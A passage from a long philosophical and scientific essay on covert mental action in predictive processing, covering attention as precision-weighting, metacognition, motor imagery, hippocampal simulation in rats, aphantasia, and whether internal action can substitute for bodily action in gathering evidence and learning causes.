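4. The inner active states change them, and the loop begins again.

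The person who came in from the snow first estimated the room's temperature with a mean of 24.8 degrees and a precision of 1.25 (0.25 from the prior plus 1 from the skin). An inner particle that detected overconfidence could lower Π to 0.5, but that alone would leave the mean at 24.8 degrees, whereas distrusting the skin from the start would have given 23. Attention to a signal affects the estimate as well as the confidence in it, so in this case the precision of the finished belief can't stand in for attention, although Sandved-Smith and Da Costa suggest that it can. The 2021 model is closer to attention as earlier sections described it, since its higher level sets the precision of the evidence.

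The definition also lets the inner particle change m directly. It could move the estimate to 20 degrees because 20 would be pleasant, which would be wishful thinking rather than attention. Such changes are limited because the most likely lower-level states must encode what the outer blanket supports. A belief that the inner particle regularly pushed away from the evidence would no longer meet this requirement. But a mental action has to change the belief somewhat, and the paper leaves the exact conditions under which such systems exist to future work.

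### The sense of agency

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that this architecture explains how a system could have a sense of agency, rather than merely being an agent. They begin with what Friston and colleagues call a strange particle, whose active states do not directly influence its internal states, so it has to infer its own movements from their sensory effects. Friston and colleagues compare it to a fish that hunts for food but believes that a current carries it from one morsel to the next.

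The fish's internal states encode beliefs about the water, the food and its own movements, but not about themselves, so the fish can't represent that its movements depend on its internal states. A metacognitive particle can, because it has beliefs about its lower-level states. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that its belief about this dependence is the sense of agency. They measure the strength of that sense by the mutual information between the lower-level internal states and the active states, as the particle represents them.

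Suppose a particle's internal state is "left" or "right" equally often. If the particle believes that its movements match this state 90% of the time, the mutual information between the two is 0.53 bits. If it believes that they match 50% of the time, which is chance, the mutual information is zero. The equations give a value above zero only if the belief about movement varies with the internal state. One line of the derivation makes that belief depend on the sensory states alone. If those are fixed, the belief would be independent of the internal state and the sense of agency would vanish.

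Mutual information also has no direction, so a passenger whose wishes always matched the driver's turns would score highly without steering. This may be a strength in a theory of how agency feels, since people make a similar mistake, as in the shared-cursor experiment.

The argument convincingly shows that a system with no representation of its internal states cannot represent how they relate to its movements, but it doesn't show that the system needs an inner blanket. In Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's example of passive metacognition, the higher-level states encode a joint belief about the outside, the active states and the lower-level states. That joint belief already covers the relation between internal states and movement. A sense of agency, as they define it, therefore requires metacognition but not the ability to perform mental actions.

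### One mathematics for two kinds of action

Whyte and colleagues state that an agent can use expected free energy to select both eye movements and covert shifts of attention. The 2021 simulation confirms that this works for attention. Ransom and Fazelpour's objection is therefore not a reason to think that active inference can't describe covert attention.

The simulation is weak evidence that brains work this way. Whyte and colleagues say that the novelty of active inference lies in its generality, not in unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can also model covert action, so the ability to model it favours neither framework. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* describes models from both frameworks for neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity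 and try to change it by thinking. In the reinforcement learning models, the trainee's "cognitive actions" change the state of the brain and therefore the feedback.

The two kinds of action also differ in a way that the shared equation can hide. Whyte and colleagues' example of reducing ambiguity is turning on the light in a dark room. Focusing can reduce it too. In the tone example, ambiguity about what the agent would hear falls from 0.92 bits at ζ = 0.5 to 0.32 bits at ζ = 2. But turning on the light improves the signals that reach the eye, while raising ζ changes how reliable the agent takes its signals to be. If 0.5 is the correct exponent for the tones, an agent at ζ = 2 becomes 80% sure of an odd tone when it should be 33% sure. Expected free energy falls by the same amount whether or not the new confidence is justified, because the agent calculates it from its own model.

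### The thermostat problem

The definition of active metacognition may be too easy to satisfy. A heating controller might estimate a room's temperature from a noisy sensor while a second device monitors the controller's errors. When the squared errors average 4, the second device sets the sensor's expected precision to 0.25, and it raises the setting when the errors shrink. The error record is the second device's sensory state, the running average is its internal state, and the precision setting is its active state. The second device interacts with the controller only through the record and the setting.

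This arrangement has all the parts of an active metacognitive particle. The first controller's states encode a belief about the room, and the second device's running average encodes an estimate of how reliable part of that belief is. It fits Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's category of partial metacognition, in which the higher level has beliefs about only some of the lower-level parameters. They use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution that internal states encode, so such devices can have beliefs in this sense even if they don't in the ordinary sense.

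They could accept this result, since they want a vocabulary that applies to physical systems in general and suggest that researchers could in principle test whether molecules, mice or people fit it. Their use of the term "mental action" raises a difficulty, however. They say that inner particles look as if they were selecting policies to minimise expected free energy, but an observer could describe the second device that way too, even though it follows one fixed rule and never compares alternatives.

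Their example of passive metacognition makes the boundary harder to draw. By definition, the higher-level states of a passive particle cannot directly influence the lower-level ones, but the equations for the example allow them to. The example lacks an inner blanket with active states of its own. If the same influence counts as a mental action only when it passes through such a blanket, the distinction depends on how the parts are connected, not on what the system can do with them.

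*Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) presents a model with a parameter that weights prior beliefs against sensory input. When the average error falls close to a lower threshold, the parameter tends to jump to a high value, and the system relies mainly on its internal beliefs, as in mind wandering. When the error rises towards an upper threshold, the parameter drops and the system relies mainly on sensory input again. The system alternates between focus and wandering much like the 2021 agent, but it follows a fixed rule and selects no policies.

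The two systems would respond differently if their goals changed. If the tones stopped mattering and daydreaming became worthwhile, the 2021 agent, with its preferences reversed, would switch away from the tones on the same evidence that had kept it listening. The threshold system would go on as before until someone adjusted its thresholds. Covert action in the sense of the previous section requires this flexibility. The 2021 agent has it, at least for the two policies it can compare, but a system can meet the definition of an active metacognitive particle without it.

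*From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) adapts the 2021 architecture so that at some steps the agent skips comparing policies and carries out the first one as a habit. Shifts of attention made this way would be closer to Metzinger's mental behaviour than to mental action.

### Where the levels stop

If a second level controls the first and a third controls the second, something may have to control the third. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa allow any number of nested particles but argue that free energy keeps the number finite. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the system moves its beliefs from its priors, and each new level adds beliefs. Suppose a second level adds 5 units of accuracy and 2 of complexity, while a third would add 1 of accuracy and 2 of complexity. The second lowers free energy by 3 and the third would raise it by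 1, so the system does best with two levels.

They conjecture that there is always an innermost level, a "cognitive core", whose states encode beliefs but are never the object of a higher belief. A system therefore cannot fully represent itself, because it would always need another level to represent the last one.

This explains why the levels are finite, but it doesn't answer Ryle's regress, which is about how a mental act can begin. The top level still has to start acting without an instruction from above. The 2021 model offers a better answer, because its agent infers which policy to follow from its current beliefs and preferences, and this inference is not a further mental action. Active inference treats bodily movement the same way, with no separate act of choosing before each choice.

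This answer implies that the system doesn't control what happens at its core in the way it controls the levels below. A person may be able to return their attention to the tones, and perhaps train themselves to notice lapses sooner, but their control ultimately depends on processes they don't control.

### Tests and later models

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose several tests. One uses an existing task in which people move several squares on a screen to find out which one they control. The theory's measure of agency should correlate with how people behave during the task. Another test is to look for groups of brain cells whose activity starts changes in neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how other cells respond. Neuroscientists already know of such groups, including cells deep in the forebrain that release acetylcholine, so finding them would not favour this theory over a plain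 gain theory. The first test is more demanding, but a correlation would support the measure of agency without showing that there is a blanket inside the brain. To test for a blanket, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa point to methods of searching for nested blankets in recordings of brain activity.

In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) trained ten neural networks to predict an agent's position, a visual cue and the agent's energy level in a small simulated world with food. The networks learned how much weight, or precision, to give each signal, whereas earlier models of mindfulness had mostly set these weights by hand. Idei and colleagues then simulated rest by holding the energy signal at a calm value and removing all errors about position and the cue, so that the networks' imagined movements could run freely.

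A parameter, W, controlled how strongly the networks favored their own beliefs over sensory input. As W rose from 0.1 to 10, the networks imagined themselves moving more. They stayed motionless less often at high settings than at the baseline of 1 (P = 0.0012). Idei and colleagues say that low settings reproduced a state like mindfulness, but the increase in stillness from the baseline was not significant (P = 0.16). The model shows how such a parameter might affect attention, but the experimenters chose every value of W. Nothing in the model selects the value for a purpose, so it doesn't model a covert action at that level.

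Evidence from people is relevant to the second level of the 2021 model, which infers attention from how perception is going. *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* examined whether people observe their attentional state directly or infer it from their performance, in an experiment with 111 participants. On trials where the experimenters delayed the target, the odds that participants reported mind wandering rose by about 22% (P < 0.001). Participants also reported mind wandering more often when their response times had been more variable. Those who said they had been on task were slightly less confident after a delay.

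One would expect this if people infer their attentional state from evidence that can mislead them. It doesn't favor the 2021 model over other theories in which people judge their attention partly by results, because they all predict the same. The delays may also have let people's minds wander, although participants' lower confidence that they were on task suggests that some of the effect came from how they judged themselves.

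Lutz and colleagues describe a possible application to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception alternates between them. In one experiment, an attractive picture tended to dominate a neutral one, and experienced meditators reduced this advantage while meditating, but novices did not. A model with parametric depth could treat this reduction as a shift in how real or compelling the picture seemed. Lutz and colleagues say the approach is still at an early stage and present this model as one researchers could build.

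The 2021 model could be tested directly by fitting it to each person's responses in a task like the one with the tones, and estimating how precisely that person tracks their own attention. People with low estimates should take longer to notice that they have drifted than people with high estimates who hear equally well and are equally motivated. If a threshold rule with the same number of adjustable parameters predicted the lapses as well, including policies in the model would not have improved its predictions in that task. Changing the reward for noticing odd tones midway through the task would then help to distinguish the two models.

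## Imagination and thought as internal action

The agents in these models choose between attending and drifting, but they work only with the signals they receive. People can also produce experiences of their own. Someone with a key can imagine turning it in a lock without moving their hand. A theory of this ability has to explain where the imagined sensations come from and why the hand does not move. If imagining is a covert action, the theory also has to explain what makes it something the person does.

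### Turning a key in imagination

In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) calls the forward model an emulator of the body. The model uses a copy of the motor command to predict how a movement will feel. During a real movement, the brain corrects these predictions as signals arrive from the limb. Grush describes this correction as a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. As in the room example, the gain is the fraction of the error that the brain adds to its prediction. Grush argues that to imagine a movement, the brain must set the gain to zero so that the senses have no effect, and stop the command from reaching the muscles.

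To see why the gain matters, suppose each command should turn the key by 30 degrees, and the person imagines three commands in a row while the real hand stays at 0 degrees.

| Gain | After one command | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 51 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

With a gain of 0, the imagined key makes a quarter turn. With a gain of 0.5, signals from the motionless hand keep pulling the estimate back, and the key never turns more than 30 degrees, no matter how many commands follow.

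Grush compares imagining a movement to using a flight simulator, where the controls move no aircraft but the instruments still respond. He contrasts this with the view that activity in the brain's motor areas is enough for imagery. On that view, the pilot would be moving her hands with no simulator attached. A plan to turn the wrist is different from the feeling of the wrist turning, so something has to convert one into the other. The feeling can be quite specific. Ridderinkhof and Brass (2015) quote an Olympic marksman who feels the initial pressure of the trigger when imagining a shot.

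Grush's evidence includes amputees who still feel the missing limb. Those whose limb was paralysed for some time before the amputation often cannot move the phantom, while the others often can. An emulator of a paralysed limb would have learned that motor commands produce no movement. Patients who cannot move the phantom know which movement they cannot make, so they seem to plan the movement without feeling it. The pattern fits the theory well, but Grush relies on a colleague's personal communication for it and acknowledges exceptions.

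Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, explains imagination without a separate emulator. In his theory, an imagined action is a real one that the brain prepares but stops before it produces movement. Preparing the action evokes the perception that usually follows it, because the two have often occurred together. The person at the door prepares to turn the key and "feels" the bolt give. That sensation prompts them to prepare a push, which evokes the sight of the hallway, and the chain can continue.

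Grush's objection does not apply to this version, because Hesslow includes the evoked sensations that the pilot without a simulator lacks. The remaining disagreement is small. Hesslow avoids the term "internal model", but he accepts that his associations could explain how the brain builds one, if a model is only a pattern of connections that gives the right outputs. Grush accepts that an emulator could be a table of remembered commands and results, though he prefers one whose parts correspond to parts of the body. These two kinds of emulator differ most in unfamiliar situations. A table has no entry for a key with a handle twice as long, but a model that represents force and leverage could predict that the key would turn more easily. Hesslow answers that people combine familiar experiences. He has never flown an aeroplane, but he can imagine it because he has pulled levers and looked out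 of aircraft windows.

Clark points out that imagination poses a special difficulty for predictive processing. If the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations of the movement, then thinking about the movement should cause it. The proposed solution is precision-weighting. The system runs its generative model forward to the feel of the turning key and lowers the precision of prediction errors from the hand. The errors then neither correct the imagined turn nor drive the muscles, so a single adjustment seems to meet both of Grush's requirements.

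But *M-Autonomy* noted that starting a real movement also requires the system to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still. If that weight falls before both real and imagined movements, something else must determine which occurs. This could be the confidence attached to the descending signal in Parr and colleagues' account of movement. The person could imagine the turn by keeping this confidence low, and perform it by raising it. Predictive processing therefore also needs two settings, one for the signals coming up from the hand and one for the reflex that moves it.

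Ignoring the hand in this way need not involve a false belief. The hand's signals are reliable but, like those of the thermometer outside the window, they carry no information about what would happen if the key turned.

All three theories need something to keep an imagined movement from being carried out, and clinical evidence supports this. Hesslow cites a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who was asked only to imagine a hand movement but made it without being aware of it. *Imagining is not doing but involves specific motor commands* (2012), a review of such evidence, argues that imagery includes real commands to the muscles, which inhibition blocks somewhere in the motor system. This explains the patient's movement but does not favour any of the three theories.

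### Imagined movements and real ones

In *The timing of mentally represented actions*, Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc (1989) compared imagined walks with real ones. Blindfolded participants walked to targets 5, 10 or 15 metres away, or imagined doing so, and timed themselves with a stopwatch. The imagined and real walks took about the same time, and both took longer for more distant targets. When participants carried a 25-kilogram load, the real walks took no longer than without it, but the imagined ones took about 30% longer.

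All these theories predict the match in the first condition. But participants might simply have known how long such a walk takes and stopped the watch accordingly. The mismatch under load could mean either that the imagined walk depended on a sense of effort or that people believed a heavy load would slow them down. Hesslow himself regards evidence from timing as only suggestive.

Some effects are better evidence because people are less likely to produce them from general knowledge. Hesslow describes an experiment in which people imagined exercising their legs, and their heart rate and breathing increased in proportion to the imagined effort. In another experiment, Ronald Finke used prisms that shift everything a person sees to one side. People who point at a target through these prisms miss at first and then adapt. Finke found that imagining the pointing errors was enough to produce the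 adaptation, so the imagined errors apparently changed the system that controls the arm.

Imagined movement can also give people answers they could not otherwise reach. When Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people how far they could tilt a glass of water before it spilled, people predicted this better if they imagined tilting the glass. *Concepts as plug & play devices* suggests that some information sits in special-purpose systems that people cannot access directly through deliberate thought, and that running a simulation makes it available. The person at the door may likewise be unable to say which way the key turns until they imagine turning it. Imagination therefore has an epistemic use even though it brings in no new information from outside.

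These experiments show that people can learn from movements they do not make. But all the participants had years of practice with walking, pointing and pouring, so the results don't show whether such simulation depends on past movement. *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, a critical review, argues that the psychological mechanisms of motor imagery are still poorly understood.

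### Images that nobody steers

Generating an image is not enough for covert action. Someone may dream of turning a key in a lock without having set out to imagine anything, and the mechanisms described so far would explain this image as easily as a deliberate one. Vivid dreams even meet Grush's two conditions, because the senses have little influence during them and the muscles are largely blocked.

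An artificial system illustrates the same point. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, describe the Helmholtz machine, a network that pairs a generative model with a recognition model, which infers causes from data. While "awake", it receives data from the world. While "asleep", it trains itself on data it has produced:

1. The generative model draws a cause, such as a key turning in a lock, and produces the sensations that this would cause.
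2. The recognition model infers a cause from those sensations.
3. The training procedure compares the inferred cause with the one that the generative model drew, and adjusts the recognition model to reduce the difference.

The machine produces images without input, and these images improve its later perception. But it draws their causes at random, in proportion to their probability under the model, rather than selecting them to gain information. Its imagining is therefore useful, but it is not an action.

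Steering adds a goal that persists while the images change. Someone who wants to know which way the key turns might imagine turning it left, remember that the bolt moved the other way, imagine turning it right, and stop when they have the answer. Pezzulo's commentary on Metzinger draws on his earlier work with Cristiano Castelfranchi, which treats thinking as the control of imagination. In this view, thinking uses the same abilities as controlling the body, such as choosing between options, holding back a response and monitoring progress, but applies them to simulations. *An Active Inference view of cognitive control* (Pezzulo, 2012) proposes that this control evolved from early organisms' ability to predict the immediate results of their movements. On this account, their descendants predicted further ahead and eventually did so without moving, which let them rehearse actions.

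Nothing seems to control Hesslow's chain of associations. Each image prompts the next, so the thought of the hallway might lead to the coats hanging there, and then to last winter. But Hesslow also holds that a simulated action can be sustained, like holding a cup. He uses this to explain how a monkey remembers where food is hidden. As long as the monkey prepares to lift the right card, it "sees" the food underneath. A sustained preparation to get into the house could similarly keep the person's thoughts on the lock. To count as steering, the preparation would also have to favour images that help with the goal, and stop once the person has what they need. Hesslow's theory allows for this but doesn't explain how it would work.

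Metzinger proposes that mental action takes up thoughts supplied by mind wandering, which would mean that undirected thought still has a role in directed thought. He calls this the cognitive affordance hypothesis, after the term in psychology for an opportunity for action that a situation offers. He adopts a theory of bodily action in which the brain prepares several movements at once and they compete until one wins, and he suggests that wandering thoughts compete in a similar way. While the person stands at the door, thoughts of the back window, a neighbour and supper may all come to mind. Metzinger compares people to sleepwalkers who occasionally wake up and take control of a movement that has already begun.

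The hypothesis helps with Ryle's regress by explaining how a thinker can have options without first deliberately thinking of each one. It does not explain why one thought prevails over the others. Deliberate thinking can also start without wandering thoughts. If a friend asks which way the key turns, for example, the question supplies the topic. This is compatible with Metzinger's claim that supplying candidates is a central function of mind wandering, since mind wandering need not be their only source.

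Metzinger links the stream of thoughts to the default mode network, a group of brain areas active at rest, and links taking control to a frontoparietal network that can flexibly change its connections to other areas. He predicts that experimentally restoring a sleeper's control would turn an ordinary dream into a lucid one, in which the dreamer can direct their attention at will. That result would support his account of control, but not the claim that mind wandering supplies the ideas people can then pursue deliberately. To test that claim, researchers could suppress people's mind wandering for a while and see whether they then had fewer such ideas.

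In both lucid and ordinary dreams, the body lies still and the brain generates a world, but in Metzinger's account only the lucid dreamer can control attention. The difference between them therefore cannot be the ability to produce images.

### Rats at a fork

Simulation may be directly observable in animals. In an experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman, which Hesslow describes, rats explored a T-shaped maze with food at both ends. The left arm led to a dark box and the right arm to a light one. The experimenters then gave the rats shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats immediately went right, although nothing bad had happened to them on the left. Hesslow proposes that a rat begins to prepare a left turn, which evokes the sight of the dark box and with it fear, and the fear stops the turn.

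Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point*, recorded the activity of cells in the hippocampus as rats reached such a fork. The hippocampus is important for memory, and many of its cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. From these cells, they could reconstruct the location that the activity represented from moment to moment. As the rats paused to choose, this location swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. It swept ahead more than behind, which suggests that the activity represented possible future routes rather than the one just taken.

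Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found similar sweeps in rats moving freely, with no fork in front of them. The sweeps alternated between left and right in successive cycles of a brain rhythm. They extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep, the phase in which people have most of their vivid dreams. The sweeps therefore look more like an automatic way of sampling the surroundings than like a choice of what to consider, so the rat at the fork may not have been weighing its options. A rat might still use what the sweeps represent, much as Metzinger's thinker uses a stray thought.

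Nalluru and colleagues interpret the sweeps as samples from a generative model and predict that silencing part of the hippocampus during the phase of the rhythm when the sweeps occur should impair short-term planning. An impairment would show that rats rely on the sweeps, but not that they steer them.

The best evidence for steering comes from *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023). The experimenters trained a computer to match rats' hippocampal activity to places while the rats ran on a treadmill in a virtual arena. They then disconnected the treadmill, so that running had no effect, and had the computer read the rats' hippocampal activity instead. The rats could move themselves, or an object, to a goal in the arena by activating the representation of the right place, and could keep it active.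 When the goal moved, they changed the representation to match.

This meets most of the earlier test for covert action, because the rats redirected an internal process when the goal changed. But the rats saw the effects of their brain activity on a display, so they had sensory feedback that is absent when thinking with the eyes closed. The computer had also learned to decode brain activity from rats that were running. The study therefore shows that an animal can control representations of places without moving to them, but not how an animal that had never moved would acquire such representations.

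### Awake under curare

The experiments described so far involve people and animals that could move if they tried. *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine* (Smith, Brown and colleagues, 1947) describes an experiment on a man who could not. Some behaviourists had argued that thinking consists of speech or other movements too slight to notice. If so, a drug that paralyses the muscles should also stop thought. Scott Smith, an anaesthetist, took a curare drug at two and a half times the dose needed to stop his breathing, while colleagues kept him alive with artificial ventilation. He remained conscious throughout and could afterwards report what people had said and done around him.

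Smith's experiment is strong evidence against the view that thinking requires muscles to contract, even though it involved only one man, because a single clear exception refutes a universal claim. It does not count against Grush's or Hesslow's accounts. Curare acts where nerves meet muscles, so Smith's brain could still prepare movements and evoke their consequences. The experiment also shows more about awareness than about control, since following events in a room requires less control than working out a problem. And Smith had moved and spoken for decades before he took the drug, so his case indicates only that an experienced thinker can do without movement for a short time.

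### Thinking without pictures

Abstract thought is harder for these theories to explain than imagining a key. Hesslow answers that simulated actions can themselves be abstract. A person can imagine "going to Paris" in one step, without imagining every movement of the journey, and then picture the Eiffel Tower. Metzinger suggests that abstract thinking simulates actions people first performed with their bodies, such as speaking or arranging symbols. This account fits multiplying 23 by 4 in one's head well, since people learn to multiply aloud or on paper.

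Treating thought as imagination works less well for understanding that there is no largest whole number. No picture of a number shows this, and although a person can say the argument silently, the imagined sound of the words does not explain why the conclusion follows. The generative models of predictive processing have an advantage because their upper levels represent causes far removed from any sensation. A system could in principle run only those levels and choose a step in reasoning because of the belief it expects to reach. That would be covert action, though not imagination in the usual sense. None of the theories in this section models such reasoning in detail.

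Some people report no voluntary mental images, a condition that Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala named aphantasia in *Lives without imagery* (2015). They can still plan a journey or remember which way a key turns. This is a problem for Hesslow's account if each step in a thought needs a conscious image to prompt the next one. He could reply that the brain's sensory areas carry out the simulation without any image becoming conscious.

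Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*. They could use activity in the primary visual cortex to tell which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. In people with ordinary imagery, this activity matched the activity for seeing the same pattern, but in people with aphantasia it did not. So their attempts to imagine produce activity specific to the pattern, but do not seem to recreate perception in the way Hesslow's theory requires. Other researchers could still find a closer match elsewhere in the brain, and some people with aphantasia may rely on words or a sense of space instead.

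Most of the 21 people with aphantasia whom Zeman and colleagues questioned said that they dreamed in images. Their brains can apparently generate pictures, but they cannot call them up at will. Imagery and control over thinking can therefore occur separately, since ordinary dreamers do not control the images they see, and a person with aphantasia can deliberately work out a route without any images.

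## Whether covert action can replace overt action

A person under curare can think through a problem while no muscle moves. Imagine a system that is always in this position. It receives signals, weights them and runs its model forward, but it has no way of affecting anything outside it. Many accounts hold that a predictive mind has to act, which seems to rule such a system out. Covert action offers an argument for letting it back in:

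1. A predictive mind needs action.
2. Goal-directed control of one's own attention and imagination is action.
3. A system without motor outputs could have such control.
4. So a system without motor outputs could have what a predictive mind needs.

The argument uses "action" in different senses in premises 1 and 2. The usual support for premise 1 comes from theories in which action changes the input until it fits the prediction. Premise 2 is false in that sense, because someone who turns up the gain on one voice at a party does not change the sound that reaches their ears. Premise 2 is true if a process counts as an action whenever the system can start, redirect and stop it to suit its goals, but then the usual reasons for premise 1 no longer support it.

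If action is defined broadly enough to include both overt and covert action, Premise 1 would be true even if a predictive mind needed movement in particular. It would therefore not follow that covert control is enough.

Theorists want a predictive mind to act for several reasons, and the argument might still work for some of them. Action gathers new evidence, makes predictions true and keeps the organism alive. It also helps a system calibrate precision, tell causes from correlations and learn which effects it causes itself. If covert action could do all this, the double meaning would not matter.

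### Gathering evidence

In the earlier example of an object whose appearance matches its true shade 80% of the time, doubling the precision exponent ζ counts one glimpse twice, so the belief changes exactly as it would after a second, agreeing glimpse. A real second glimpse would disagree with the first 32% of the time. On average, one glimpse provides 0.28 bits of information about the shade and two provide 0.46, whatever weights are chosen.

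A general result in information theory, the data processing inequality, lies behind this. If X is the state of the world, Y the data a system holds, and Z anything the system works out from Y, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Attending, remembering and imagining all process input that a person has already taken in. They can help the person use more of the information in that input, which is often worthwhile because people rarely use all of it, but they cannot increase how much information the input carries.

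A system can keep learning without moving if signals keep arriving. Whyte and colleagues simulate binocular rivalry with an agent that chooses which eye's signals to attend to. Signals from the attended eye are right 70% of the time, and those from the other eye are no better than chance. If both possibilities are equally likely, an attended signal provides 0.12 bits of information and an unattended one provides none. The agent's uncertainty about the neglected picture grows until attending to that picture would be more informative, and the agent then switches its attention. This covert action gains evidence, but only from the two pictures that reach the eyes throughout, and it could not reveal a third picture behind the agent's head.

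*Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) illustrates the limits of learning from a fixed supply of data. It compares two ways of learning how the parts of a computer system affect one another. The passive method used data from normal operation. Its estimates stayed uncertain about conditions outside normal operation, and its error levelled off while still high. The active method chose interventions that pushed the system into unfamiliar configurations and collected data there.

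### Making predictions true and staying alive

Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, imagines standing under a scalding shower. The best explanation of the sensations is that the water is too hot, and every test will confirm it. A system whose only aim was to find out the state of the world could stop once it had this accurate belief, even while its skin burned, whereas a person turns the tap or gets out.

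The equation for free energy separates the two achievements. In one of the forms that Whyte and colleagues give, it is the sum of two terms:

F = gap + surprise

F is the sum of the gap and the surprise. The gap is the distance between the system's beliefs and the best beliefs it could draw from its data, and the surprise measures how improbable the data are under its model. Bruineberg gives the example of a lizard that is too cold. Suppose the gap is 3 and the surprise is 5, so F is 8. Perfect inference would remove the gap and lower F to 5, leaving the lizard quite certain that it was cold. To reduce the surprise, the lizard has to crawl to a sunny rock.

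Reweighting can lower an animal's surprise without changing the state of its body. If a lizard lowered the precision of its expectation of warmth, a cold morning would no longer be improbable under its model. Its free energy under that model would be low without it having moved, but it would still be too cold to live. Bruineberg distinguishes the expectations in an animal's model from the range of states in which its body can survive. Covert action can alter only the expectations, because the body fixes the range.

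Covert action can make a system's predictions about itself come true. The simulated agent that lost its focus preferred to be focused, and it regained its focus by redirecting its attention. Someone who expects to know what 23 times 4 is can make that prediction true by working it out in their head. A cold hiker can also plan the route to a hut in their head, but they have to walk there to get warm.

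### Calibrating precision

A system's precision is calibrated when the reliability it expects of a signal matches the signal's actual reliability. The system can estimate that reliability from a series of errors, but it needs something to compare the signal with to find those errors. A system that senses temperature, for example, can compare its readings only with more readings, never with the true temperature.

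An agent can learn how reliable its sensors are without moving, by comparing their readings. Suppose three thermometers hang side by side and their errors are independent. The variance of the difference between two readings is then the sum of the two thermometers' variances. If that variance is 5 for thermometers 1 and 2, 10 for 1 and 3, and 13 for 2 and 3, then the variance of thermometer 1 is (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1. The variances of thermometers 2 and 3 are 4 and 9.

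This fails if the thermometers share an error. On a wall that catches the afternoon sun, all three read too high together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A person can expose it by carrying one into the shade or dipping it in melting ice. A system that can't move has to wait for a cloud, and covert action can at most direct its attention to the readings when the cloud comes. So calibration depends more on varied conditions than on movement itself, but movement is the dependable way to get them.

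### Telling cause from correlation

Through a window, someone watches a light and a fan in another room. Each is on half the time, and when the light is on, the fan is running 90% of the time. With A for the light and B for the fan, P(A) = P(B) = 0.5 and P(B | A) = 0.9. These figures determine how often each combination occurs:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Light off | 0.05 | 0.45 |

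If the light (A) turns on the fan (B), the probability that both are on is P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the fan turns on the light, it is P(B) × P(A | B) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probabilities of the other three combinations are also the same under both models. Each glance through the window therefore multiplies the odds between the models by 1, so the odds stay the same however many times someone looks.

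Changing the precision of the glances makes no difference, because 1 raised to any power ζ is still 1. If the watcher instead reweighted only the signals about the fan, the calculation might favour one model. But it would favour the same model whichever one was true, because both predict the same sights through the window.

Imagination does not settle the matter either. If the watcher imagines switching on the light, one model predicts a running fan and the other an even chance of one, but the watcher already had both predictions. Vance (2017) makes a similar point about movement in *Action Prevents Error*. He denies that visual imagery could make a patient's reaching more accurate, because imagination provides no relevant feedback.

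If the watcher can enter the room, they can switch on the light at times they choose and check the fan. If the light causes the fan to run, they will find it running 90% of the time. If the fan causes the light, switching on the light by hand doesn't affect the fan, so they will find it running 50% of the time. Each trial in which the fan is running therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Five such trials multiply them by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which takes the watcher from even odds to 95% confidence. A trial in which the fan is off divides the odds by 5.

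A more powerful learner at the window would do no better. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) points out that even an arbitrarily expressive neural network cannot, in general, derive the results of interventions from observations alone. But observational data can identify a causal effect if the learner already knows the system's structure and that structure meets certain conditions, as Lange (2025) notes in *Causality in the human niche*. The order of events also helps. If the light always comes on before the fan, the fan does not switch on the light. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing methods can recover a unique causal model from ordered sequences, given standard causal assumptions.

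Such assumptions often exclude hidden common causes, and here one would be easy to miss. If a timer were on half the time, and the light and the fan each followed it about 95% of the time, the table would be the same. The timer could also start the light slightly before the fan. Someone who switched on the light by hand would soon discover that it had no effect on the fan.

Intervening cannot fully replace watching, either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the results of interventions do not always determine what a passive observer would see. Someone who operates the light all day learns what it does to the fan, but not how often the light comes on when left alone.

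### Learning what one causes

A system that acts can also learn which changes in its input it caused. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares two kinds of simulated agent navigating a small grid. One kind knows exactly which moves it has made. The other must infer from its observations which policy it has been following before it can decide how to go on. The second kind performed comparably to the first, so an agent can learn what it causes without a copy of its own commands. But this requires its observations to depend on its actions, and a system without outputs cannot affect its observations of the outside world.

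When a system observes its own states, however, it can experiment without moving. Suppose that tones seem vague to a listener whenever their mind wanders. Wandering might make the tones seem vague, or the vagueness might make the mind wander. The listener can test this by deliberately turning their attention to the tones at some moments and away from them at others, and observing whether the vagueness changes. As with the light and the fan, the experiment works by setting one variable and observing what happens to the other.

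Covert action can teach a system how its attention and imagination affect its beliefs, but it is less good at showing whether those beliefs have improved. For example, a traveller learns that their mental packing checks miss phone chargers by arriving without one.

### Other people's experiments

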